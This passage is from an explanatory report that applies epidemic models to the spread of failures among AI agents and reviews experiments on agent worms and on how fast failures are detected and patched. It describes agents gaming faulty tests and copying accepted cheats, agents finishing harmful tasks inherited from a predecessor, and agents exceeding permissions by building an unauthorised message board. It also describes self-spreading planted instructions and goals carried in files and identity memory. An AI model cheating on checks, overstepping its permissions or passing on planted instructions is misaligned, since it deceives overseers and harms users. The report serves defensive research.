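A patch may also protect an agent only partly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* contrasts classic worms, where fixing the bug makes a machine immune, with worms that spread through language models, for which there is no complete fix. Attackers can get past the published defences by adapting to them. If a patch blocks only some of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, it must block more than a share 1 − 1/R0 of them to end the outbreak, even if every agent has the patch at all times. In this example, that share is 78%. With a weaker patch, faster patching lowers the resting level but never clears the failure.

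### Constant attack from outside

Outside attacks (α above zero) keep creating new cases, as accidental faults did in the two-state model, so zero cases is no longer an equilibrium. Schastlivaia and Karjauv's range for α starts at 0.0001 per day, so no failure-free equilibrium exists anywhere in that range, although they describe populations with R0 below one as tending towards such an equilibrium.

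The resting level i now solves a quadratic equation, in which D stands for the denominator of the infected-share formula:

(1 − D·i)(b·i + α) = (b/R0)·i

The equation has exactly one positive solution, so this version of the model has a single resting level for each set of rates, and that level does not jump suddenly as the rates change.

The next table gives that level for the original model without the patching repair. Only b varies between rows, and the other rates are the same as in the example above with ν = 0.05.

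| R0 | Infected share, no outside attack | α = 0.0001 per day | α = 0.005 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 34% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 38% | 39% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 62% |

Without outside attacks, the infected share is zero up to R0 = 1 and then starts to climb. Even weak attacks, which would compromise a given susceptible agent about once in 27 years, make the rise around R0 = 1 gradual. Under the strongest attacks in the range, which compromise each susceptible agent about once every 200 days, the threshold hardly matters because the infected share would be 28% even if agents never compromised one another.

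Schastlivaia and Karjauv propose that AI companies monitor R0 continuously and raise an automatic alert when it goes above one. At R0 = 0.5 and α = 0.005, that alert would not go off even with a third of the agents infected. An operator also needs to know α, but can't separate it from b using a daily count of new cases, because a steady stream of cases could come from outsiders or from other agents. Someone has to trace where each compromised agent picked up the failure. Otherwise the operator might cut the links between agents when the attacks are arriving through web pages.

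### Eight sectors, and where their numbers come from

Schastlivaia and Karjauv based their transmission rates on the share of attacks that succeed against AI agents. Their main source was *DoomArena* (2025), a security-testing framework that ran attacks on agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, as they did customer-service tasks or used a web browser. Some runs included a defence that stopped the task once it detected an attack. Schastlivaia and Karjauv cite success rates of 22.7% to 78.6% for GPT-4o. They also used rates of 65% for blockchain agents, from more than 500 tests, and 55% for medical agents.

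They weighted these sources by confidence and sample size, then multiplied by "connectivity factors" to turn the success rates into transmission rates. The resulting estimates cover eight sectors:

| Sector | Agents | R0 | Source of the attack data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and academic | 3,000 | 2.353 | *DoomArena*, web browsing |
| Medical | 223 | 1.293 | Tests on medical agents |
| Customer service | 17,333 | 0.469 | *DoomArena*, retail tasks with a defence |
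| Blockchain and trading | 200,000 | 0.282 | Tests on blockchain agents |
| Enterprise assistants | 4,855 | 0.276 | *DoomArena*, airline tasks |
| Retail bots | 2 million | 0.136 | *DoomArena*, retail tasks |
| Development tools | 85 | 0.075 | *DoomArena*, computer use |
| Critical infrastructure | 32,000 | 0.002 | US cybersecurity standards body (NIST) |

Several entries are odd. Schastlivaia and Karjauv label the research sector "low" risk and the medical sector "moderate", although research has the higher R0 and they write that it needs immediate attention. They constrain R0 to between 0.1 and 10, but the values for development tools and critical infrastructure are below 0.1. The value for critical infrastructure is even below the minimum of about 0.006 that their ranges for b, g and μ allow. Customer service, where the tests included a defence, has more than three times the R0 of retail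 bots, where they did not. Different detection rates or connectivity factors might explain that gap.

A more serious problem is that the tests measured attacks from outside rather than transmission between agents. In *DoomArena*, an outside attacker targets a single agent, so the results are more useful for estimating α than b. The transmission rate between agents also depends on how often a compromised agent sends others something that could compromise them, and the connectivity factors were guesses at that frequency.

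Even the highest transmission rate in the guessed ranges, combined with the lowest success rate for GPT-4o, implies only about one dangerous contact every four days. In the example with R0 = 4.5, an outbreak takes 25 days to double. If a compromised agent sent one dangerous message a day and half worked, the transmission rate b would be 0.5, nine times the top of the range. R0 would then be above one even with the fastest detection and turnover that Schastlivaia and Karjauv consider, provided exposed agents activate quickly. They also adjusted their parameters to fit epidemic thresholds and their own sense of realism, so little can be concluded from a few sectors coming out near the threshold.

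Success rates also depend heavily on the model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports a set of attack tests on newer models, in which the overall rate of unsafe actions on medical tasks ranged from about 17% to 62% across four combinations of language model and agent software. Scaling the medical R0 in proportion, from the 55% that Schastlivaia and Karjauv used, gives values from 0.4 to 1.5. The tests differ, so this is only a rough indication, but changing the model could plausibly move the sector across the threshold.

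The sector figures are too weak to support a ranking of the sectors, but the repaired equations don't depend on them. An operator can put rates from its own system into the formulas for R0, the resting level and the required patching rate, which hold for any rates as long as agents mix roughly at random.

Matsuoka offers a way to replace the connectivity factor with quantities an operator can measure. The average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises is its contacts per day, times the number of days it stays active, times the chances that a message is delivered, works on the recipient and leaves a lasting change. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 25%, an agent that makes four contacts a day for ten days compromises two others on average.

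Each defence acts on a different factor. Isolating agents from one another reduces contacts, and detecting a compromised agent and revoking its credentials shortens the time it is active. Quarantining suspicious files or messages lowers the chance that they are delivered. If quarantine halves that chance, and a startup configuration that agents can't change cuts the chance of a lasting effect from 25% to 10%, an agent that would have had two victims on average has 0.4.

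Most experiments so far have measured only some of these factors. *AgentWorm*, for instance, measured how often an attack succeeded at each step but assumed that every agent had five contacts per cycle. Contacts may be the easiest factor to measure, because an operator can count them from logs of which agents read which messages and files, without staging an attack.

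## How do slow detection and slow patching change the outcome?

A compromised agent can spread the failure until it is isolated. Detection latency is the time from the compromise to its discovery, and the time to isolate runs from discovery until the agent can no longer reach others. Their sum averages 1/g, where g is the removal rate, so shortening either one raises g. Patching delay is the time from discovery to the removal of the weakness that let the failure in. It determines whether a cleaned agent goes back to work as vulnerable as before, but it does not change g.

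Since R0 = b/g, an outbreak can grow only if the mean time from compromise to isolation is longer than 1/b. With b = 0.4 per hour, that threshold is 2.5 hours, and in the running example the mean is ten hours. Suppose the team spends eight of those hours noticing the problem and two isolating the agent. Making isolation instant would lower R0 only from 4 to 3.2. To stop outbreaks from growing, the team would also have to cut the time it takes to notice a compromised agent from eight hours to less than 2.5.

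An agent stops spreading the failure directly once the operator isolates it, even if the operator doesn't clean it until days later, but the files it has already written can keep spreading the failure.

### Cleaning without a patch

Without a patch, cleaned agents can catch the failure again, and in the running example they do so after three hours and twenty minutes on average. The share of agents with the failure therefore stays at 75%, even though the team cleans 1.8 million agents a day.

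If every cleaned agent also gets a lasting patch, the model becomes SIR and the outbreak ends. At its peak, a share 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0 of the population is compromised, which is 40% at R0 = 4. But the share z that is compromised at some point solves z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), which gives 98% at the same R0. Patching agents only after they fail therefore saves very few of the others.

Keeping cleaned agents switched off until a patch is ready is worse in one respect, because switched-off agents can't absorb transmissions of the failure the way patched agents do once they are back at work. In the model, the failure then eventually reaches every agent.

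*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of cleaning up without fixing the cause. OpenAI agents had built an unauthorised message board in a shared package repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, which about 1,200 agents went on to use.

### The same average, a different outbreak

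An operator can use the critical mean to tell whether an outbreak can grow, but not how fast. The two-state model assumes a constant chance of removal per hour, so the time an agent stays compromised follows an exponential distribution. With a mean of ten hours, almost 10% of compromised agents are removed within the first hour, while 37% stay compromised for more than ten hours.

Call the time that an agent stays compromised L. In a young outbreak growing at rate r, the rate of new cases t hours ago was e^(−rt) times what it is now. Adding up what the older cases still contribute gives

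r = b(1 − E[e^(−rL)])

where E stands for the average over agents. For exponential removal, that average is g/(g + r), and the equation gives the familiar r = b − g, or 0.30 per hour. If the operator removes every agent at exactly ten hours, the average is e^(−10r) and r comes to about 0.39.

| How long agents stay compromised (mean always 10 hours) | Growth per hour | Doubling time | Chance that one introduction dies out |
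|---|---|---|---|
| Half for no time at all, half for 20 hours | 0.20 | 3.5 hours | 51% |
| Exponential | 0.30 | 2.3 hours | 25% |
| Until a scan that each agent gets every 20 hours, at staggered times | 0.34 | 2.0 hours | 15% |
| Exactly 10 hours | 0.39 | 1.8 hours | 2% |

R0 is 4 in every row, and every version settles with 75% of agents compromised. Early growth differs because most compromised agents in a growing outbreak are recent cases, so removing agents within a few hours of compromise slows it most. The last column, the chance that the outbreak dies out, is 1 − r/b, where r is the growth rate and each compromised agent causes new cases at random at rate b.

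At the start of a cascade, a monitor that detects half of all compromises immediately and the rest after 20 hours is more useful than one that detects every compromise after ten hours. Both have a mean detection time of ten hours, so an operator who reports only the mean can't tell them apart.

### How far the failure has spread when someone notices

Suppose detection times are exponential with a mean of ten hours, and nobody removes any agent before the first discovery. The next event is a new compromise with probability b/(b + g), or 80%, and a discovery with probability 20%, however many agents are compromised. At the first discovery, an average of 1 + R0, or five, agents are compromised. In about one outbreak in nine, more than ten are.

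With a fixed latency the numbers are much larger, because nobody finds any agent early by luck. The outbreak grows at the full rate b until the first agent's time is up:

| Fixed detection latency | Compromised agents at the first discovery (average curve) |
|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 3 |
| 10 hours | 55 |
| 24 hours | 15,000 |
| 36 hours | 640,000 |
| 48 hours | 995,000 |

Each extra hour of delay multiplies the number of compromised agents by about 1.5, until uncompromised agents start to run out. Delay after the first discovery has the same effect. If a team finds one compromised agent when there are five, then spends six hours deciding whether it is an isolated fault, about 55 will be compromised by the time it decides.

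Watching only part of the population delays the first discovery. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant calculate that, in a population of N machines, a defender must monitor on the order of N/ln N to get an early warning of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. After a time of ln(ln N)/b, about ln N machines are infected, so a defender who monitors one machine in every ln N can expect to be monitoring one of the infected machines. In a population of a million agents with b = 0.4 per hour, this means monitoring about 72,000 agents to get a warning after six or seven hours.

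### When a late response causes cycles

A delay can also stop a population from settling at all. Imagine an operator who adjusts the cleaning effort to a dashboard. The basic removal rate is 0.1 per hour, and the operator adds 0.02 per hour for each percentage point of agents that the dashboard shows as compromised. If the dashboard is τ hours out of date, then

dc/dt = b·c(1 − c) − [0.1 + 2c(t − τ)]·c

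where c(t − τ) is the compromised share τ hours ago. The equilibrium is 12.5% whatever the delay, but it isn't always stable. While the outbreak grows, the dashboard shows an older and smaller number, so the operator cleans too little. After the peak it still shows the high number, and the operator cleans hard while the share is already falling. The share drops far below 12.5%, the operator relaxes, and the few remaining compromised agents start the next wave.

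Linearising as before gives the delay at which this begins. A small disturbance x changes at the rate −0.05x − 0.25x(t − τ), where the first term pulls x back towards zero immediately and the second does so after a delay of τ. A steady oscillation with angular frequency ω is possible when cos(ωτ) = −0.05/0.25 and ω = √(0.25² − 0.05²), which gives ω = 0.245 per hour and τ = 7.2 hours. With a shorter delay, disturbances die away. With a longer one, they grow into a cycle, whose period is about 26 hours when the delay is just above 7.2 hours. This change is called a Hopf bifurcation. If the operator reacts half as strongly, the system remains stable with a delay of ten hours but settles at 21%.

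In the two-state model, a fixed delay before cleaning doesn't by itself cause cycles. The 75% equilibrium stays stable even if every agent is cleaned exactly ten hours after its compromise. Cycles require another delay, such as in the operator's reaction or in the return of agents to the susceptible pool.

Late return is what drives the cycles in Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Bifurcation Research of a Worm Propagation Dynamical System*. Their worm spreads among 750,000 computers through the network and through 50,000 removable drives. An intrusion detection system flags computers that behave oddly, but it watches each for a time τ before it quarantines them, to avoid false alarms. A computer is susceptible (S), infectious (I), flagged and waiting (D), quarantined (Q) or immunised (R). With F for the number of infected drives, M for all drives and N for all computers,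 the equations are:

dS/dt = −bSI/N − uFS/N + ωR − φS

dI/dt = bSI/N + uFS/N − gI − θI

dD/dt = φS + θI − φS(t − τ) − θI(t − τ)

dQ/dt = φS(t − τ) + θI(t − τ) − δQ

dR/dt = gI + δQ − ωR

dF/dt = uI(M − F)/N − vRF/N

Here b is 0.698 per second. Antivirus software cures infectious computers at a rate of g = 0.02, and the detection system flags them after about five seconds (θ = 0.2). False alarms (φ) are rare, about two a day per computer. Quarantine lasts 20 seconds on average (δ = 0.05), and immunity lasts 12.5 seconds (ω = 0.08, different from the frequency above). The rates u and v describe how drives pass on the worm and lose it. The drives play the same role as shared files among AI agents.

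Yao and colleagues put the critical delay at 35 seconds. With a 30-second delay, the number of infectious computers settles at a steady level, but with a 60-second delay it rises and falls indefinitely. Computers flagged in one wave wait, go through quarantine and become susceptible again at about the same time, leaving the worm a large new group to infect.

An operator would see an outbreak collapse, then a quiet period that looks like success, and then another outbreak. The operator couldn't tell from the start of the first wave that more would follow, because the curves for delays of 5, 15, 45 and 90 seconds almost coincide there. Beyond the critical delay, longer delays make the waves larger and further apart.

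The critical delay of 35 seconds applies to a very fast worm and patches that wear off almost immediately. If every rate in the model were slowed by the same factor, so that b was 0.4 per hour, the critical delay would be about 61 hours. If patches never lapsed, the waves would stop because the susceptible computers would run out.

A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out the main harm of detecting a compromise late. It shows how a late return to service can produce waves, but it assumes that computers in the waiting state don't infect others. *Modeling and Analysis of Bifurcation in a Delayed Worm Propagation Model* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) states this assumption outright for a simpler version of the model. Because of the assumption, network R0 is about 3.2 whatever the delay. If flagged computers went on spreading the worm for another 35 seconds, each infection would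 lead to more than 20 further ones in a clean population.

Adding a second, faster response can let a system tolerate a longer delay in a slow one. In a related model with slow cleaning, from *Hopf Bifurcation in an SEIDQV Worm Propagation Model with Quarantine Strategy* (Yao, Xiang and colleagues, 2012), adding an immediate quarantine raised the critical delay from 42 to 74 seconds. With a delay of 100 seconds, quarantine also lowered the peak number of infectious computers from 170,000 to 40,000.

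### What Internet worms taught about reaction time

The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for people to organise a response. Most worms were slower. Shakkottai and Srikant estimate that defenders have about (ln N)/b to respond, where N is the number of vulnerable machines. That gives about seven hours for a worm like Code Red, with N = 360,000 and b = 1.8 per hour, and about 35 hours in the running example.

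Even when a patch exists in time, it can be distributed too slowly to prevent a large outbreak. In Shakkottai and Srikant's model of the Code Red worm, machines download the patch from a fixed number of servers, each of which can deliver patches 300 times as fast as one infected machine can infect others. The worm still reaches 200,000 machines in about seven hours, and clearing it takes about 25 hours. The servers deliver a constant number of patches per hour while the worm grows exponentially, so they have almost no effect on it for most of the outbreak.

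The outbreak is much smaller if patched machines pass the patch on. When the patch spreads γ times as fast as the worm, it reaches most machines in a time of about (ln N)/(γb), by which point the worm has reached only about N^(1/γ) of them. With γ = 2, infections in the Code Red case peak at roughly 1,000 machines, and the worm is gone in about five hours. These figures assume that few machines are infected when the patch comes out, and that the patch removes the worm and permanently protects against it. If AI agents could install fixes from one another, that channel would need strong protection, because an attacker who took it over could use it to spread something else.

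Bi, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *The damage inflicted by a computer virus*, model an outbreak in which nobody can clean or immunise a machine until an antivirus program is released at time τ. They define total damage as the time that machines spend infected plus a development cost of A/τ^α, where A and α are constants, so a faster fix costs more. In their simulations, mostly on networks of 100 machines, total damage was lowest at an intermediate delay.

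The optimal delay here must be above zero, because the assumed cost becomes infinite as the delay approaches zero. Its value depends on A and α, which Bi and colleagues chose rather than measured. In an outbreak that is still growing exponentially, the harm from waiting also rises every hour, which favours spending on speed early.

### Which agents to patch while the failure moves on

If patches are scarce and take effect immediately, it makes sense to patch the neighbours of the known cases. With a delay, many of those neighbours will have caught the failure before the patch works. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (Vuong, Lee and Eun, 2025) illustrates this on a small network with three infected machines and a transmission rate of 0.05 per link. The best machines to patch are next to the infected ones when there is no delay, further out with a delay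 of ten time units, and further still with a delay of 15.

Their method looks for the place where the edge of the outbreak will be when the patches take effect. It first estimates the probability that each machine will be infected after the delay T, assuming that infected machines stay infected. It then gives each link a weight equal to the probability that exactly one of its two ends will be infected:

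w = x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)

where x and y are the infection probabilities of the two ends. A link between machines at 90% and 10% has a weight of 0.82, while a link between two machines at 90% has a weight of only 0.18, because the worm has probably reached both already. Vuong and colleagues call the links that join an infected machine to a healthy one critical edges.

An algorithm then divides the network into two reasonably balanced parts by cutting along the heaviest links. Without further constraints, it sometimes cuts through the middle of the healthy or the infected region. Vuong and colleagues prevent this by assigning up to 10% of the machines to a side in advance. The known cases and their direct neighbours go on the infected side, and the healthy machines furthest from any case go on the other. The available patches then go to machines along the boundary. In numerical tests, this method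 protected more healthy machines than other policies with the same number of patches.

The method requires a list of the agents infected at the start, and slow detection makes that list out of date. If the list shows which agents were compromised ten hours ago and a patch takes five hours to take effect, the operator needs to defend the infection's boundary as it will be five hours from now, 15 hours after the list was accurate. The operator also needs a map of which agents read which others' messages and files. Logs can supply this map, but agents may form new links during those 15 hours.

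### Seconds in the laboratory, days in the field

Two 2026 systems give measured times for AI agents. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that checks for harm after an agent's actions, tells the agent how to undo the damage and then writes a rule to block similar actions in future. These steps correspond roughly to detection, cleaning and patching. The agents ran on GPT-5, and the average times were:

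| Type of agent | Detecting the incident | Containing and repairing it | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 7 seconds | 11 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Does household tasks in a simulation | 9 seconds | 22 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 12 seconds | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |

The system detected 94% to 100% of the incidents, depending on the type of agent. However, Xiao and colleagues wrote its checks from the descriptions of risks in the test sets, so the checks were tailored to the kinds of risk being tested. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer in the household and browser tests.

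Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, is faster. It records what each agent has read and, after an alert, blocks the harmful actions of every agent that the bad data has reached. Its built-in detectors took a median of 136 to 200 milliseconds to raise an alert when an agent exceeded its permissions or its time limit. In the main tests, the system confirmed containment a median of 180 milliseconds after the alert.

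Those main tests measured containment, not detection, because the researchers triggered the alerts themselves at chosen moments. The built-in detectors don't react to false data that agents pass on within their permissions, so another monitor has to notice it. The delay before the alert still mattered. In one smart-home test, the alert came 15 seconds after an assistant began work. By then, bad data had reached 15 of 81 tasks, and a lamp had received seven wrong commands.

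Detection and containment may also be slower in larger populations. When Zhan and colleagues spread a workflow of 63 agents over 63 logical sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. The system never confirmed containment in 22 runs, and at least one harmful action followed the alert in 21 of them. A removal rate measured on a few agents may therefore overestimate the rate in a large population.

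Response times for whole organisations are much longer. Xiao and colleagues cite 2024 figures from the security company Mandiant, in which discovering or containing a break-in often takes days to months. Vuong and colleagues cite older figures for patching. The security company tCell found that organisations took about 38 days on average to patch critical vulnerabilities, and Google's Project Zero found that software makers took 15 days on average to fix vulnerabilities already under attack. Installing the patch may not be enough. After the Heartbleed bug exposed servers' memory, administrators also had to replace encryption keys and revoke certificates.

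A step-level time, such as AIR's 12 seconds, starts when a monitor begins to check an action and ends when it reports an incident. It covers only the actions the monitor checks and the incidents it detects. A breach-level time starts when an attacker first gets in, which investigators often have to work out afterwards, and includes the days when nobody was looking in the right place. It also covers an organisation's whole incident, which may involve many machines, while g refers to a single agent.

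Using these two times as 1/g would give very different values of R0. With b = 0.4 per hour, the 38 seconds AIR needs to detect and repair an incident in a browser would give an R0 of 0.004, and a breach-level time of ten days would give 96.

R0 depends on the mean duration of all compromises, including those the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of compromises within 30 seconds, and the other 5% last ten days before someone finds them by other means. The mean is then about 12 hours and R0 is 4.8, higher than in the running example, even though the median detection time is under 30 seconds. Halving the 30 seconds would barely change the mean. To get below the critical mean of 2.5 hours, the operator would have to cut the misses to about 1% or find the missed agents within about two days.

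## How readily does bad behaviour pass from one AI agent to another?

The running example assumes a transmission rate b of 0.4 per hour. In reality, a failure spreads only if a compromised agent puts the bad material into a message or file, another agent reads it, and that agent adopts it. Several experiments from the second half of 2026 measured some of these steps, most often adoption.

### Taking over an unfinished task

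Wu and colleagues at Tencent measured the adoption of bad behaviour with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated office and technical tasks. In each task, an agent can inspect the situation, finish the job safely or take a prohibited action.

The researchers ran every task in three versions. In the normal version, the agent received a legitimate request. In the direct version, a user explicitly asked for the prohibited action. In the inherited version, the agent took over from a predecessor that had already looked into the case and chosen the prohibited action as its next step. The agent's only new instruction was "Continue". The predecessor was a Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals. A log outside the agent's control recorded its actions, so harmful talk alone did not count.

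| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to finish a harmful job than to start one on request. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from safe to harmful on nine tasks and from harmful to safe on none. Qwen's five-point rise means little, because it went from safe to harmful on two tasks and from harmful to safe on one, and the researchers ran each version only once.

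Most of the effect seems to come from an action in the inherited history that is ready to run. When the researchers cut the history short, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm, even when it was given three quarters of the history. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of 60 shortened runs, and in all six the history still ended with a complete action. DeepSeek's lack of harmful runs is not evidence of resistance, because it never completed the task safely either. Of its 60 shortened runs, it ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

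No agent in the benchmark had a successor, so the results provide evidence about q, the chance that an agent adopts the bad behaviour, but not about d, the number of handoffs.

A separate audit by the same team looked for channels that could carry handoffs. In one public system for testing coding agents, two supposedly separate runs could exchange data over a default network. The researchers supplied the address, so nobody knows how often agents would find it on their own.

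### Cheating without an attacker

The predecessor in RogueHandoff-20 came from a model altered to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used ordinary released models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

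The study includes 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it played. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to read. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when teams were not given it, 4 of 68 agents did. So telling agents how their work will be graded can lead many of them to start cheating at once, without seeing another agent do it, at least on tasks they can't complete honestly.

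From the second round on, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example did most of the damage:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

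The standard epidemic calculation assumes that every exposure has the same independent chance of passing on the behaviour. If that held here, exposure to three cheats would have raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate to about 89%, but it reached only 68%. Some combinations of agent and problem probably don't lead to cheating, however many examples the agent sees. If so, the standard calculation overstates the effect of repeated exposure.

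Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents take the label "accepted" as permission, and the code shows them a method that passes when every honest attempt fails. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

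Agents also carried the cheating over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Resetting the conversation therefore seems to remove most of this failure, which makes it much easier to clean up than one that agents write into their long-term memory.

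Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Not all of its developer's models are this resistant. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite ordering with earlier models. They trained small coding models that learned to trick the testing software, then showed those models' code to clean agents as reference material for other tasks. When shown ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%.

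The form of the cheat also mattered. One trick looked like ordinary test configuration, while the other made the program stop early, which looked out of place in a solution. Claude Opus 4.7 used the second trick in only 19% of submissions. The adoption rate therefore depends on the model, the cheat and how the cheat is presented.

### Does it pass on a second time?

A chain of transmission ends when an agent adopts bad material but never mentions it again. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted where chains break. In these runs, the material told agents to perform an action, such as writing an advertisement to a file, and to pass the instruction on. At each link, an agent carrying the material and an agent without it had up to ten turns each, and then both lost their conversation history.

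| Carrier | Passed it on | Carrier failed to spread it | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with planted instructions | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent that saved it in its identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent that saved it in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The identity file is the one the software loads into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. Agents that saved the material anywhere else often ignored it when the next session began. About 88% of later carriers used the identity file, so a later carrier passed the material on in roughly half of its meetings, or once every two meetings on average. A carrier that used another file needed about six meetings to pass it on once.

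These agents had little else to do. Agents with a coding task spread the material less, mainly because carriers focused on the project and failed to mention the material. Agents were also more suspicious when the prompt described the exchange as part of an agent network.

When the researchers moved the experiment to a simulated social network, they could not get spread through posts alone because reposts were too diluted to convince the next agent. They also searched posts up to March 2026 from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages. However, a few accounts wrote most of the posts, and there was no clear sign of messages spreading from their first recipients to other agents. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

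Whether bad behaviour spreads also depends on the content of the message. In teams of six coding agents, a planted ideology of AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash but not among copies of GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. However, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both passed on instructions for actions in the chains.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant served one person and had a private memory. The assistants could not talk to each other and were linked only by files that people shared. The main tests used 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 assistants, over 10 to 20 time steps. One file contained a planted goal, which ranged from favouring a soft drink to causing a security breach, with instructions to carry it forward.

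| Model | Adopted the goal after reading it | Chance that a chain made another hop | Assistants that ended up with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 0.71 | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 0.84 | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 0.93 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 0.98 | 98% |

The chance of another hop accounts for simulations that ended while a chain was still going. When that chance is 0.71, half of the remaining chains end every two hops, compared with every 34 hops when it is 0.98.

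Clean assistants' limited exposure to the goal slowed its spread more than their resistance did. When a clean assistant read a file, the file contained the goal only 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Compromised assistants often left the goal out of what they wrote, especially GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. However, they showed no measurable loss of the goal from memory over the 15 time steps for which the researchers tracked it. In the two-state model, g was close to zero because nobody was cleaning the compromised assistants.

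The attacker's server restored the full text in files that compromised assistants sent to it, so the table doesn't show how well assistants copy the material unaided. In a version without the server, tested only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one file compromised 21% of assistants and reached a second hop in 30% of runs. The material was lost mainly because assistants left it out of their files (32% of files at the first hop and 65% at the second).

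The models differed partly in how much it cost to find a text that spread. For GPT-OSS-120B assistants, the search took 109 trial runs and less than $2 in model fees. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it took 4,002 runs and about $200. The researchers stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when the success rate was still about 0.2, so it is unknown whether a longer search would have succeeded. All of these texts came from a search for something that spreads, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes would spread as far.

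### From chains to outbreaks

To study whole outbreaks, the same researchers built three populations of 30 assistants, planted three files in each and ran them for up to 60 time steps. The goal spread to 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Assistants compromised in the first 15 steps went on to compromise an average of 1.3 others with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.6 with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2.1 with Kimi-K2.6. For those compromised in the next 15 steps, the averages fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 as clean assistants ran out. Each average for the first 15 steps is based on only 19 to 30 cases, and a single assistant that compromised 19 others raised the Kimi-K2.6 average.

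These numbers are not quite R0 as the two-state model defines it, because R0 counts new cases until removal and nothing here removed the goal. The end of the run and the shortage of clean readers limited the count instead. In a larger and longer-lived population, each early case of the same behaviour could lead to more new cases.

The researchers designed the schedules so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone, placing 65% to 80% of assistants within three hops of a starting point. The share of assistants reached is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what would happen in a real office.

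The number of compromised assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to how fast people exchange files. That may well be right, but in a population of 30 that starts with three cases, the number of cases can double only about three times, which is too few to distinguish steady growth from exponential growth that is already slowing down.

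Vaid studied larger populations, in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents said nothing. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

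About 21 of the 191 agents that were free to choose (11%) cheated in that round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the cheating must have had another source. A further experiment suggests that the source was the faulty test all the agents shared, which kept producing uncopied cases while copying went on. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. None cheated when the record was empty.

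On the other programming problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, although those networks also had a planted cheater. The same model in the same kind of network was therefore above the threshold on one task and apparently far below it on another.

### A few agents do most of the spreading

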